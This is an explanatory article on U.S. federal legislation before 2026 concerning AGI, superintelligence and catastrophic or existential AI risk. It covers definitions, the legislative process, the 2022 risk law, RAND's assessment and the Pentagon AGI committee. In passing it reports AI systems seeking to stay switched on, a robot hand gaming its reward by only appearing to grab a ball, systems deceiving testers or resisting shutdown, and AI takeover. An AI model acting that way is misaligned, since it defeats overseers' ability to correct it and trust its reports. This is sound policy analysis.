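# Superintelligence and long-term AI risk in U.S. federal bills before 2026

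## How Congress makes AI law, and the words its bills use

Between 2017 and the end of 2025, members of Congress wrote a small number of bills about artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than any that existed at the time, and about the risk that such systems could cause a catastrophe. Some of the bills would have set up committees to study the issue. Others would have subjected developers of the most powerful models to government examination, and one of these would have fined a developer at least $1 million for each day it refused to take part. Congress enacted very few of these measures, mainly a 2022 law on global catastrophic risk and a 2025 provision for a Pentagon committee on advanced AI. Both passed as parts of annual defense bills, and neither places any requirements on AI companies.

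### The basic terms and where the worry came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system about as capable as a person across most kinds of task. A program that only plays chess or only translates French does not qualify, however good it is, and engineers call it narrow AI. The exact definition of AGI is unsettled, and each bill words it differently. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote four senators who led a bipartisan working group on AI and acknowledged that there was no widespread agreement on a definition. The senators asked congressional committees to write a better one.

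In ordinary speech, artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system more capable than people across most kinds of task. The gap between AGI and ASI is narrower in the bills. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human ability and meets two further conditions. A system might therefore count as superintelligent under their bill at a level of ability that another senator's bill calls AGI.

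A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the think tank Federation of American Scientists, gives coding, planning and scientific reasoning as examples of the work such models support. Because the most capable models change over time, people who draft laws usually set a fixed threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common threshold is 10^26 operations.

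Long-term AI risk is harm expected from AI systems more capable than those in use when a bill was written, however soon those systems arrive. For example, software that could write and debug other software on request was a distant prospect for someone drafting a bill in 2017, but the Federation of American Scientists counts it among the ordinary abilities of leading systems in May 2026.

In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Center for a New American Security, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers rank crises by how well governments can respond. They define a catastrophic event as one that requires a state's highest level of response and that the state cannot manage at first. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization. Drexel and Withers complain that people use "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably.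 Federal law has distinguished the two terms since 2022 and reserves "existential" for extinction.

Concern about superintelligence predates the bills. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good reasoned that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all such work could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human ability far behind. The speed of the process is open to doubt, since each round of improvement may be harder than the last. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough for them to control. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, examined the problem of control in *Superintelligence* (2014). He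 argued that a machine can combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives a capable machine reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Such a machine could endanger people without any malice toward them. The Federation of American Scientists sorts current opinion into three camps: those who think AI is overhyped, those who think it is a powerful but manageable technology like electricity, and those who think it may lead to superhuman systems beyond human control.

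The argument stayed mostly among academics and technologists until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The program had 100 million users within two months, and CNAS credit it with letting an unprecedented number of people experience directly what AI could do. Companies and governments began to mention catastrophe in official documents. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic published a policy that ties its safety measures to a model's potential for catastrophic harm, OpenAI formed a team to prepare for such harm, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could cause it. That year Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, both told the Senate Judiciary Committee of dangers that might extend to all of humanity, in testimony that Wasil and Durgin excerpt. Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that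 acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection is good evidence that the idea came up in hearings but a poor guide to how many members believed it. Some of Congress's interest also predates ChatGPT. Members had put AGI into a bill in 2017, and two senators introduced the catastrophic risk bill of 2022 five months before ChatGPT's release.

### From introduction to signature

Any member of the House of Representatives or the Senate can introduce a bill, so its introduction shows only that one legislator wanted it. The bill receives a number, with the prefix H.R. in the House and S. in the Senate, and the chamber refers it to a committee with authority over its subject. A House bill may go to several committees. The House's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017*, the first of the bills to define AGI, went to six.

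Many bills stop in committee. Committees receive far more of them than they can examine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide from Congress's nonpartisan research staff. The committee's chair decides which bills get attention and may call a hearing, where witnesses speak for and against a bill. The more important step is the markup, a meeting where members amend the text and vote on it. If a majority agrees, the committee reports the bill, which means recommending it to the whole chamber, and the bill goes onto a calendar of measures eligible for a floor vote. Party leaders choose bills from that calendar, but never reach many of them.

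The House and Senate handle bills very differently on the floor. A House majority can generally pass what it likes, and for most bills the House uses a shortcut that allows 40 minutes of debate and no amendments but requires a two-thirds vote. In the Senate, no rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill. Opponents can keep talking, or threaten to, and stopping them usually takes 60 of the 100 senators and several days of floor time. Leaders avoid this delay by asking for unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse. A bill that nobody much minds may therefore pass in moments, but a single determined opponent could make a bill with majority support take more floor time than the leader is willing to give it.

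The other chamber must then pass the same text. If it prefers different wording, the two chambers exchange amendments or appoint a conference committee to write a compromise. The President then has 10 days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

A bill has to get through all of this within a single two-year Congress. The 115th Congress ran from January 2017 to January 2019, the 116th to January 2021, the 117th to January 2023 and the 118th to January 2025. The 119th convened on January 3, 2025 and ends in January 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress* (2016) explains that a pending bill survives a summer recess and the break between the first year and the second. It dies at the final adjournment. A sponsor who wants to try again in the next Congress must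 reintroduce the bill under a new number and find a committee chair willing to take it up. The Senate version of the FUTURE of AI Act went to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced in December 2017 and was still there when the 115th Congress ended. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of September 2025 had more time. It remained pending after the year ended, and in February 2026 AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and proposals, still listed it as proposed and not enacted.

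### Which words bind anyone

Press coverage of AI legislation tends not to distinguish between documents of very different legal weight. A framework has the least. It is a published outline of legislation its sponsors want, with no bill text or number. No committee receives it, and Congress cannot vote on it. Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework on extreme AI risks in April 2024. Romney did not introduce a bill on the subject until that December, weeks before the 118th Congress ended.

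Even after Congress enacts a bill, only some of its sentences oblige anyone to act. The Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, is a useful example because it contains every kind of sentence. A "sense of Congress" clause near the top states that AI is advancing toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains and that the United States "must establish" a testing program. Despite the word "must", this clause requires nothing. Such clauses record an opinion and have no force of law, even in an enacted statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2016). Agencies do watch them for early signs of what Congress may require later.

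A definition fixes what a term means for the purposes of one act, and its practical effect depends entirely on the clauses that use the term. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system", using the 10^26 threshold, and also defines artificial superintelligence. The duties on companies concern advanced systems. Superintelligence comes up only in the Department of Energy's work, such as judging whether a tested system might reach it and drawing up options in case one does. Removing the definition of superintelligence would therefore leave companies' obligations unchanged.

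A bill can also allow its definitions to change after enactment. The 2017 bill would have let an advisory committee revise the definition of AGI as it saw fit. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution, which goes through the same stages as a bill.

An operative duty is an instruction to someone, usually given with the word "shall". Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, each developer of an advanced system shall join the testing program and hand over materials on request, which may include its code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model acquires in training). Nobody may release such a system without complying, and the daily fine enforces both rules. The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days to create the program. The 2017 bill would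 have placed its main duties on officials and advisers, and would not have required companies to do anything. The Secretary of Commerce would have appointed a committee of 19 voting members to study AI and report on it.

### The defense bill as a vehicle

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy for the Defense Department each year and authorizes its spending. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) counts the 794-page act for fiscal year 2025 as the 64th consecutive annual NDAA. Bloomberg Government's *Must-Pass Defense Policy Bill in Flux in Congress* (2025) uses the usual Washington term for it, "must-pass". Because the NDAA passes so reliably, members whose own bills have little prospect of a floor vote try to attach them to it, including bills that belong to committees with no responsibility for defense.

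Attaching a measure to the defense bill avoids most of the obstacles. The measure doesn't need its own floor time or a separate 60 votes. Senate rules seldom require an amendment to be about the bill's subject. When House and Senate negotiators write their compromise as a conference report, neither chamber may amend it, so a member who dislikes one section can oppose that section only by voting against the whole bill.

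A version of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law in 2022 as part of the annual defense act, the NDAA. Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill on June 23, 2022, and the committee that Peters chaired approved it that August. In October its text appeared in the Congressional Record (2022) as part of a proposed amendment to the NDAA. The bill itself reached the Senate calendar on December 13 but never had a floor vote. The NDAA, with a version of the measure included, became law ten days later. A count of successes by bill number alone would miss this law, and legislative tracking services record the bill's outcome differently. LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) lists it as "died in chamber", while Congress Docket's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) lists it as incorporated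 into the defense act.

Much the same thing happened three years later. Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025) in July 2025 to create a Pentagon steering committee on AGI. On December 7, negotiators released a compromise NDAA with a provision closely resembling the bill, as DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reported, and the NDAA became law on December 18. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, which keeps the two co-chairs and the deadlines from Rounds's bill. The committee must be set up by April 1, 2026, report by January 31, 2027 and expire at the end of 2027. The law removes AGI from the committee's name and drops Rounds's definition of AGI but still uses the term, so the Pentagon is now legally required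 to plan for AGI without a definition of it in the law.

Negotiators, most of them from the armed services committees, decide what goes into the final defense authorization act, and they can drop a measure that one chamber has already passed. The measures that survive tend to concern the government's own conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes five sections under the heading of AI, and all five direct the Defense Department. One forbids the department to use systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and another requires it to set up a team to assess the models it buys or builds. Neither of the two successes imposed a duty on private developers, but two cases are too few to prove that such a duty could not pass this way.

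### The main proposals, 2017 to 2025

| Date | Proposal | Sponsors | Concept introduced | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | FUTURE of AI Act (H.R. 4625, S. 2217) | Reps. Delaney, Olson and others; Sens. Cantwell, Young, Markey | Artificial general intelligence | Died in committee, January 2019 |
| June 2022 | Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act (S. 4488) | Sens. Portman, Peters, Cornyn, Hassan | Existential risk and global catastrophic risk | Became law within the FY2023 NDAA, December 2022 |
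| June 2023 | National AI Commission Act (H.R. 4223) | Reps. Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and others | Expert commission on AI regulation | Died January 2025 |
| September 2023 | Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act | Sens. Blumenthal, Hawley | Licenses for advanced models | Framework only |
| November 2023 | AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Sens. Thune, Klobuchar and others | Self-certification | Died January 2025 |
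| April 2024 | Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks | Sens. Romney, Reed, Moran, King | Extreme risk | Framework; bill followed in December 2024 |
| April 2024 | Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Sens. Cantwell, Young and others | AI Safety Institute with a basis in statute | Died January 2025 |
| December 2024 | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Sen. Romney and others | AI Safety Review Office | Died January 2025 |
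| July 2025 | S. 2604 | Sen. Rounds | Pentagon steering committee on AGI | Similar text became law as section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA, December 2025 |
| September 2025 | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal | Artificial superintelligence, loss of control, scheming | Pending at the end of 2025 |

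## Existential risk and global catastrophic risk in federal law

The federal definition of existential risk comes from an emergency-management law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Senators Portman, Peters, John Cornyn and Maggie Hassan wanted the government to prepare for unlikely but enormous disasters. The Federation of American Scientists backed the bill in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, arguing that pandemics and climate change had already caught the federal government unprepared. The Act is now sections 821 to 825 of the U.S. Code's *Title 6*, which covers domestic security. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organization RAND, assessed six threats, including AI, for the Department of Homeland Security under the Act.

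### How the definitions changed

Peters's committee changed the definitions that the senators had introduced in June 2022, and they changed again before enactment. In the Senate's reported text of the bill, the original definitions are struck out and the committee's are in italics.

| Term | Introduced | Committee text | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | "the risk of human extinction" | "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" | Same as committee text |
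| Global catastrophic risk (the risk of events that would do this) | "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization at the global scale" | Same as introduced | "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale" |
| Global catastrophic and existential threats (threats that could cause this) | "significant harm or destruction of human civilization at the global scale", or extinction | Same as introduced | "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure or significant harm to human civilization" |

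The first definition of existential risk itself used the word "risk", which left it unclear whether a very remote possibility counted. The new wording uses "potential", which requires only that the outcome could happen. It also covers slow or indirect routes to extinction. An event that permanently ended farming would qualify even if the last people died decades later.

The definition of global catastrophic risk included the word "destroy" through the committee stage, and *Senate Report 117-254*, which explains the committee's text, mentions risks that could destroy civilization. The version that Congress passed as part of the defense act omits the word. This barely changes what the definition covers, because anything that destroys civilization also significantly harms it.

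The definition of threats changed more. At first a threat had to endanger civilization "at the global scale" or lead to extinction. The enacted definition contains neither phrase and adds the failure of critical infrastructure, which need not be global.

All three versions give the same examples of threats. Five are specific: nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, and collisions with asteroids or comets. The sixth is a general phrase about "intentional or accidental threats" that come from developing or using emerging technologies. The Act does not name AI, which falls only under this general phrase. The sponsors did have AI in mind. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's press release, *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, presented the bill as a way to help counter the abuse of AI. The statutory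 phrase is broader than abuse, since "accidental" also covers systems that cause unintended harm. Officials and researchers later singled out AI from this general phrase. Pielke is describing their reading of the Act when he lists AI, in *Global Existential Risks*, among the areas that Congress asked the government to assess.

### Three hard cases

If AI systems came to run the world's governments and economies, and people lived on in good health but could never take back control, this would not be an existential risk in federal law unless it would later lead to human extinction. It would probably be a global catastrophic risk, since the permanent loss of self-government looks like a significant harm to civilization. But the Act defines neither "harm" nor "civilization", and someone could argue that a population richer and healthier than today's had suffered no setback.

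A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity is much easier to classify. It would kill more than 800 million people, which is a global catastrophe on any reading. One threshold that Willis and colleagues discuss is 10 million deaths, which comes from a paper submitted to the United Nations disaster-risk office. The pandemic would not be existential, because nine-tenths of humanity would still be alive. The classification would be the same if attackers had used AI to design the pathogen. The Act names pandemics, and an engineered one would also count as a threat from emerging technologies.

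Under the enacted wording, a months-long power failure confined to the United States would not be a global catastrophic risk, because the harm is not at the global scale. Yet a cyberattack capable of causing that failure would fit the definition of a "global catastrophic and existential threat", since it could produce a systemic failure of critical infrastructure. Read literally, the Act therefore has a strange result: something can be a global catastrophic and existential threat without posing either a global catastrophic risk or an existential one. An official who disliked this result could argue that the word "global" in the term must mean something. The June 2022 wording did not raise this question, because its definition excluded purely national failures.

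The blackout would count as a "catastrophic incident", a separate term in the Act for a disaster that causes extraordinary damage or severe disruption "in an area". The Act's plans for feeding and sheltering people apply to such incidents, so they would cover the blackout however officials read the definition of threats.

### The philosophers' wider definition

Philosophers who write about existential risk usually treat extinction as only one form of it. Willis and colleagues quote Bostrom's definition of a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's examples of curtailed potential include a misguided world government and a badly programmed superintelligence. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's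 long-term potential". Ord includes a collapse from which survivors could never rebuild and a totalitarian regime the world could never escape.

Under either definition, permanent disempowerment under AI is an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. The pandemic is not one if the survivors recover, and neither is the blackout. The philosophers' classification therefore differs from that of federal law only in the case of disempowerment.

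Officials can apply the narrower definition without deciding what humanity's potential is. A department that had to list the political systems that would permanently squander that potential would soon be arguing about political philosophy, and the two parties would be unlikely to agree on the list. The meaning of extinction is also disputed. Willis and colleagues note that some researchers count a population below 5,000 as extinct, and that people disagree about whether humans who uploaded their minds to computers would still be humanity. But these disputes have little bearing on the decisions emergency planners have to make.

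Congress also avoided a dispute about how much future people matter. Bostrom has argued that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone with an impersonal concern for humankind. Much of the case rests on how many people might live in the future, which one estimate puts at 80 trillion. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that this reasoning imposes a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". A senator can vote to study extinction without taking a side in this dispute, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive.

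The narrower definition leaves out permanent catastrophes short of extinction, so the Act puts an irreversible loss of human self-government in the same class as a war from which people recover in a generation. This is a serious gap for AI, because a takeover that leaves people alive is one of the outcomes that worries researchers most.

So far the gap has had little practical effect. The Act requires an assessment of both global catastrophic and existential risk, and none of its duties applies to existential risk alone. Willis and colleagues also read the definitions broadly, considering well-being and the stability of institutions as well as deaths. The choice of definition would matter more in a law that imposed penalties, or in a later bill that borrowed the vocabulary. Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, for instance, mentions "existential threats to humanity".

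### What the Act requires

The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. They must involve senior officials from across the government, including the Defense and Energy Departments, NASA and the FBI. The Secretary must send a detailed report on the assessment to four congressional committees. The first report was due by December 23, 2023, and another is due every 10 years after.

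The U.S. Code requires each report to give expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences stated separately. The report must also analyze the most worrying threats one by one, with estimates for each "where reasonably feasible and credible". The requirement to estimate total risk has no such qualification, although that estimate is harder to produce. The report must list even very unlikely threats, explain the risks in lay language, and forecast whether the danger will rise or fall over the next 10 years.

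The committee's version contained several provisions that the enacted law omits. It would have assigned the work to the President, supported by a standing interagency committee that included the Director of National Intelligence and the chair of the Federal Reserve. It also called for a 30-year forecast of how the risk would change, a review of intelligence collection and early-warning systems, and a separate report on whether the government could keep functioning after a catastrophe.

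A second set of duties concerns the aftermath of a disaster. The Secretary must add to the government's existing emergency plans a strategy for supplying people with basic needs, which the Act defines to include food, water, shelter, communications, health services and public safety. Planners must assume that critical infrastructure is down, state and local governments are largely unable to function, and the military is fighting elsewhere or otherwise unable to help much. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of its addition to the plans, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. The provision requiring the strategy, as printed in the U.S. Code, sets no deadline for writing it, though the senators' original bill had allowed one year. A delay in writing the strategy also pushes back the deadlines for the exercise and the report.

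The Act places none of these duties on AI companies. Under the U.S. Code, it gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports. The department can therefore ask a company what its unreleased models can do, but it cannot use this law to compel an answer.

### How RAND assessed AI

The department and FEMA commissioned the 2024 study from a federally funded research center that RAND operates. Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified literature on the five threats that the Act names and on AI. They covered synthetic biology, another emerging technology, under pandemics. For each threat they asked how a catastrophe could happen, what it would do, how good the evidence was and what might reduce the risk.

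They sorted the harm into four kinds: mortality, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and "reduced human capability", which includes the loss of bodily health and of control over one's surroundings. They argued that mortality alone is not enough, since an event with relatively few deaths could still bring civil society to a halt. Including reduced capability let them consider disempowerment, even though the law's definition of existential risk mentions only extinction.

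Willis and colleagues distinguish AI from the other five threats because it has no physical effect of its own, such as an asteroid's impact, and does damage by making other dangers worse. They say someone might use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, or an AI system with influence over something important might act against human goals. To show how goals can go wrong, they cite a 2017 experiment in which Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball by rewarding it when a human observer judged that it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to have grabbed the ball.

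The study then applies this to particular disasters. An AI system that advises commanders might wrongly report an incoming nuclear attack and lead them to retaliate. Willis and colleagues think this is much more likely than a system launching weapons by itself. AI could help someone design a dangerous molecule, but that person would still need the equipment and skill to make it. Failures in finance or the power grid could spread faster than people could correct them. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in a day.

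Willis and colleagues give no estimate of their own for the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. They call it "deeply uncertain", meaning that experts cannot agree on which model of the future to use or what probabilities to put into it. They do report surveys of other people's estimates. In a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as an example. An identical survey in 2016 also produced 5 percent, and a similar one in 2019 produced 2 percent. Willis and colleagues treat these figures as a record of opinion in the field, which seems right, since respondents had no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

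The study is more definite about an AI takeover. It states that there is "no compelling evidence" that AI could disempower humanity within 30 years, and that the likelihood over a century is unknowable. The two works cited for the first statement give it little support. One concerns AI consciousness, which a system would not need in order to take control. The other asks whether the apparent sudden emergence of new abilities in language models is an illusion, but a system could become dangerous gradually. The study also warns that low confidence in an estimate does not mean a low probability. Its finding is best understood as a judgment that the evidence available in 2024 was poor, and quoting it in Congress as proof of safety would be a misuse.

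The other five threats vary widely in how well anyone can measure them:

| Threat | What Willis and colleagues report about likelihood | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Increasing, by an amount they could not determine |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Increasing |
| Pandemics | Natural pandemics becoming more likely; little evidence on engineered ones | Increasing |
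| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption in about 15,000 years | Constant |
| Asteroids and comets | One impact by a 3-kilometer object in about 10 million years | Constant or decreasing |

This table is a poor basis for ranking the threats because the estimates rest on different kinds of evidence. Geologists can date old eruptions and craters, and astronomers can track asteroids, so the supervolcano and asteroid estimates rest on physical records. The nuclear estimates depend on guesses about what leaders will do. For AI, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modeling. They concluded that only asteroids and supervolcanoes are understood well enough to say with confidence that a catastrophe is very unlikely. This is also why they did not base the study on probabilities, although the Act asks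 for them. They set out to provide estimates for individual threats where feasible, but not the combined 30-year estimate that the Secretary's report must contain.

The study's advice on reducing the risk shows how poorly the Act fits AI. Much of the Act is about helping survivors, but Willis and colleagues judged planning for response and recovery "not applicable" to an AI catastrophe because nobody knows what form it would take. They identified measures to take before a catastrophe instead. Developers could build safer systems, monitor them after release and keep the ability to withdraw them, or pause development until safety rules are in place. The Act doesn't give the government the power over developers that it would need to make any of these measures compulsory.

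On the Act's schedule, the next report is due in December 2033. A ten-year interval is sensible for supervolcanoes but may be too long for AI. GPT-4 and PaLM, which Willis and colleagues named as examples of language models in 2024, will be a decade old by then. Private organizations can publish sooner, and in May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists released *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers. Like the RAND study, it describes AI as worsening existing dangers, among them cyberattacks, manipulated information and the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

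## Artificial general intelligence as a subject of study and of competition

The 2022 Act covers AI only through a general phrase about emerging technologies. The FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, by contrast, defines AGI but contains nothing about catastrophe. Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey and Representatives John Delaney and Pete Olson introduced it on December 12, 2017, as S. 2217 and H.R. 4625. It made AGI one of the subjects a committee would study. By 2024, advisers to Congress were describing AGI as something the United States had to acquire before China did.

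### The 2017 bill

Delaney's House version distinguishes narrow AI from AGI. Narrow AI "addresses specific application areas", such as strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. AGI is a "notional future artificial intelligence system" whose apparently intelligent behavior is at least as advanced as a person's "across the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors". Because the behavior need only be "apparently" intelligent, the definition does not require deciding whether a machine really thinks or feels. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *Everything Is Not Terminator*, took "notional future" to mean that AGI was "not happening any time soon" and called the distinction "nice but unnecessary".

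The two definitions leave a wide gap. A language model that writes essays, computer code and legal memos is hard to describe as narrow, but it is not AGI either if it falls short of a person in other ways. The bill's general definition of AI would still cover it, since that definition includes any system that can learn from experience and improve. The advisory committee's power to revise these definitions was unusual for such a body but would have mattered little, because no company's obligations depended on the wording.

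The committee would have had 19 voting members: six from private industry, six from civil society, five from universities and research, and two from labor. At least two of the civil society members had to come from groups that advocate for civil liberties or civil rights. The Secretary of Commerce would also have appointed nonvoting members from eight federal bodies, including the Departments of Education and Labor and the Federal Trade Commission. The eight did not include the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, but the Secretary could have added them. Private donors could have covered up to half of the committee's spending, and the bill did not bar AI companies from donating. The committee would have had 540 days from enactment to report to Congress and the Secretary. The Secretary would then have had 90 days to send Congress recommendations.

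The bill gives the committee twelve subjects to study, including investment, jobs created or displaced, bias in algorithms and training data, ethical standards, privacy, and whether the technology would outpace consumer protection law. A second list, of ten matters for advice, adds American competitiveness, the retraining of workers and opportunities in rural communities. Neither list includes catastrophe, weapons or the loss of human control. The closest entries are the "potential harmful outcomes" of deploying AI, listed under bias, and the question of who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law. Disaster recovery appears only as an area of government where AI might save money. The committee could have studied catastrophe under a catch-all clause for other matters it thought appropriate, but the bill gives it no particular reason to do so.

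The sponsors' public statement had the same priorities. The press release from the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), lists the workforce, privacy, a climate of innovation, and unbiased AI as concerns but does not mention AGI. Delaney compared AI to the steam engine and expected its overall effect to be positive. Markey, the most worried of the five, was concerned that automation could harm workers and privacy.

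### The White House report of 2016

The bill's definition of AGI probably came from *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that the White House's National Science and Technology Council published in October 2016. That report describes general AI as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person across "the full range of cognitive tasks", and it gives the same four examples of narrow AI as the bill. The bill's main change is to add emotional and social behaviors, which makes the standard harder to meet.

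The council agreed with private-sector experts, who expected general AI to be at least decades away. It described the idea of an intelligence explosion and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. It reasoned that by dealing with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, officials would build the capacity to deal with more extreme ones later. It also said the government should pay for research on long-term capabilities and monitor the field for milestones.

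This argument has some merit, because an agency that cannot tell whether a lending algorithm discriminates is unlikely to notice that a far more capable system is deceiving it. But the argument depends heavily on the forecast that AGI is decades away. Some precautions, such as government teams that can test whether a model would resist being shut down, are justified only if the extreme risk is real, and they take years to set up. A government loses little by delaying them ten years if AGI is 40 years away, but if AGI is ten years away, the two sets of policies differ almost from the start.

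The 2017 bill kept only the council's near-term agenda. Its study list omits research on long-term capabilities and the monitoring of milestones, which were the council's main precautions in case its forecast was wrong.

### A race for AGI

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a 12-member panel appointed by congressional leaders of both parties, advises Congress on relations with China. The first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The Secretary of Defense would give the supplies they need a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets defense orders go ahead of other orders. The recommendation attached no safety conditions to the money.

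The case for such a program is that AGI could give the first country to have it a lasting economic and military advantage. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that countries first to exploit periods of rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power. If this is right, coming second would be a serious setback, and letting private investors set the pace of development is risky.

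*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that a Manhattan Project for AGI assumes that rivals will accept permanent inferiority when they could act to prevent it. China could sabotage the data centers, which are too large to hide, and the attempt to secure an advantage might start the conflict it was meant to win. The historical comparison is also weak because there is no agreement on what would count as completing AGI, whereas the physicists of the 1940s knew what a working bomb would do and could test one.

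The proposal also assumed that China was racing toward the same goal. More than a year later, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican with a strong interest in competition with China, still treated this as an open question. He wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March 2026, in a letter his Senate office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He asked how China's government views the opportunities and risks of AGI, whether its leaders are aiming for AI that rapidly improves AI, and how the United States would detect it if they were close. Congress had not created the commission's program by the end of 2025.

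Competition with China does not always lead lawmakers to favor speed. At a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" and announced a bill to make AGI safer (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). His AGI Safety Act would require AGI "to be aligned with human values" and to comply with the laws that apply to humans. He added that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, "until we know it is safe".

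Both requirements would be difficult to enforce. People disagree about values, and a test of alignment would have to detect a system that behaves well only during testing. Laws written for humans often depend on a person's intent, and they rely on fines and prison, which may not deter software. A workable bill would probably have to hold the developer or operator responsible. The 2017 bill assigned this question to an advisory committee that was never created.

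Krishnamoorthi said he was working on a bill called the AGI Safety Act, and the trade publication MeriTalk called it upcoming. There is no sign that he introduced it. The bill has no published text, so it isn't known who would have decided whether a system was safe or what the penalty would have been.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

The idea of studying AGI eventually became law in section 1535 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. The section creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which is very different from the committee of 2017. The text in AGORA gives seats to 13 named officials, all from the Defense Department. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are the co-chairs. The other officials include the second-ranking officers of the military services and the National Guard Bureau, and four under secretaries. Additional members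 may come from elsewhere in the department and from defense innovation centers. The section reserves no seats for universities, labor or civil liberties groups.

The committee's first duty is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and for mitigating their risks. This includes systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must also:

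- forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, among them AI agents and neuromorphic computing (hardware modeled on the brain);
- assess how adversaries may use AI, including any pursuit of AGI, and develop defenses;
- study how advanced AI in military networks would affect future commanders;
- write a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with guardrails, measurable goals, and estimates of the money and staff required.

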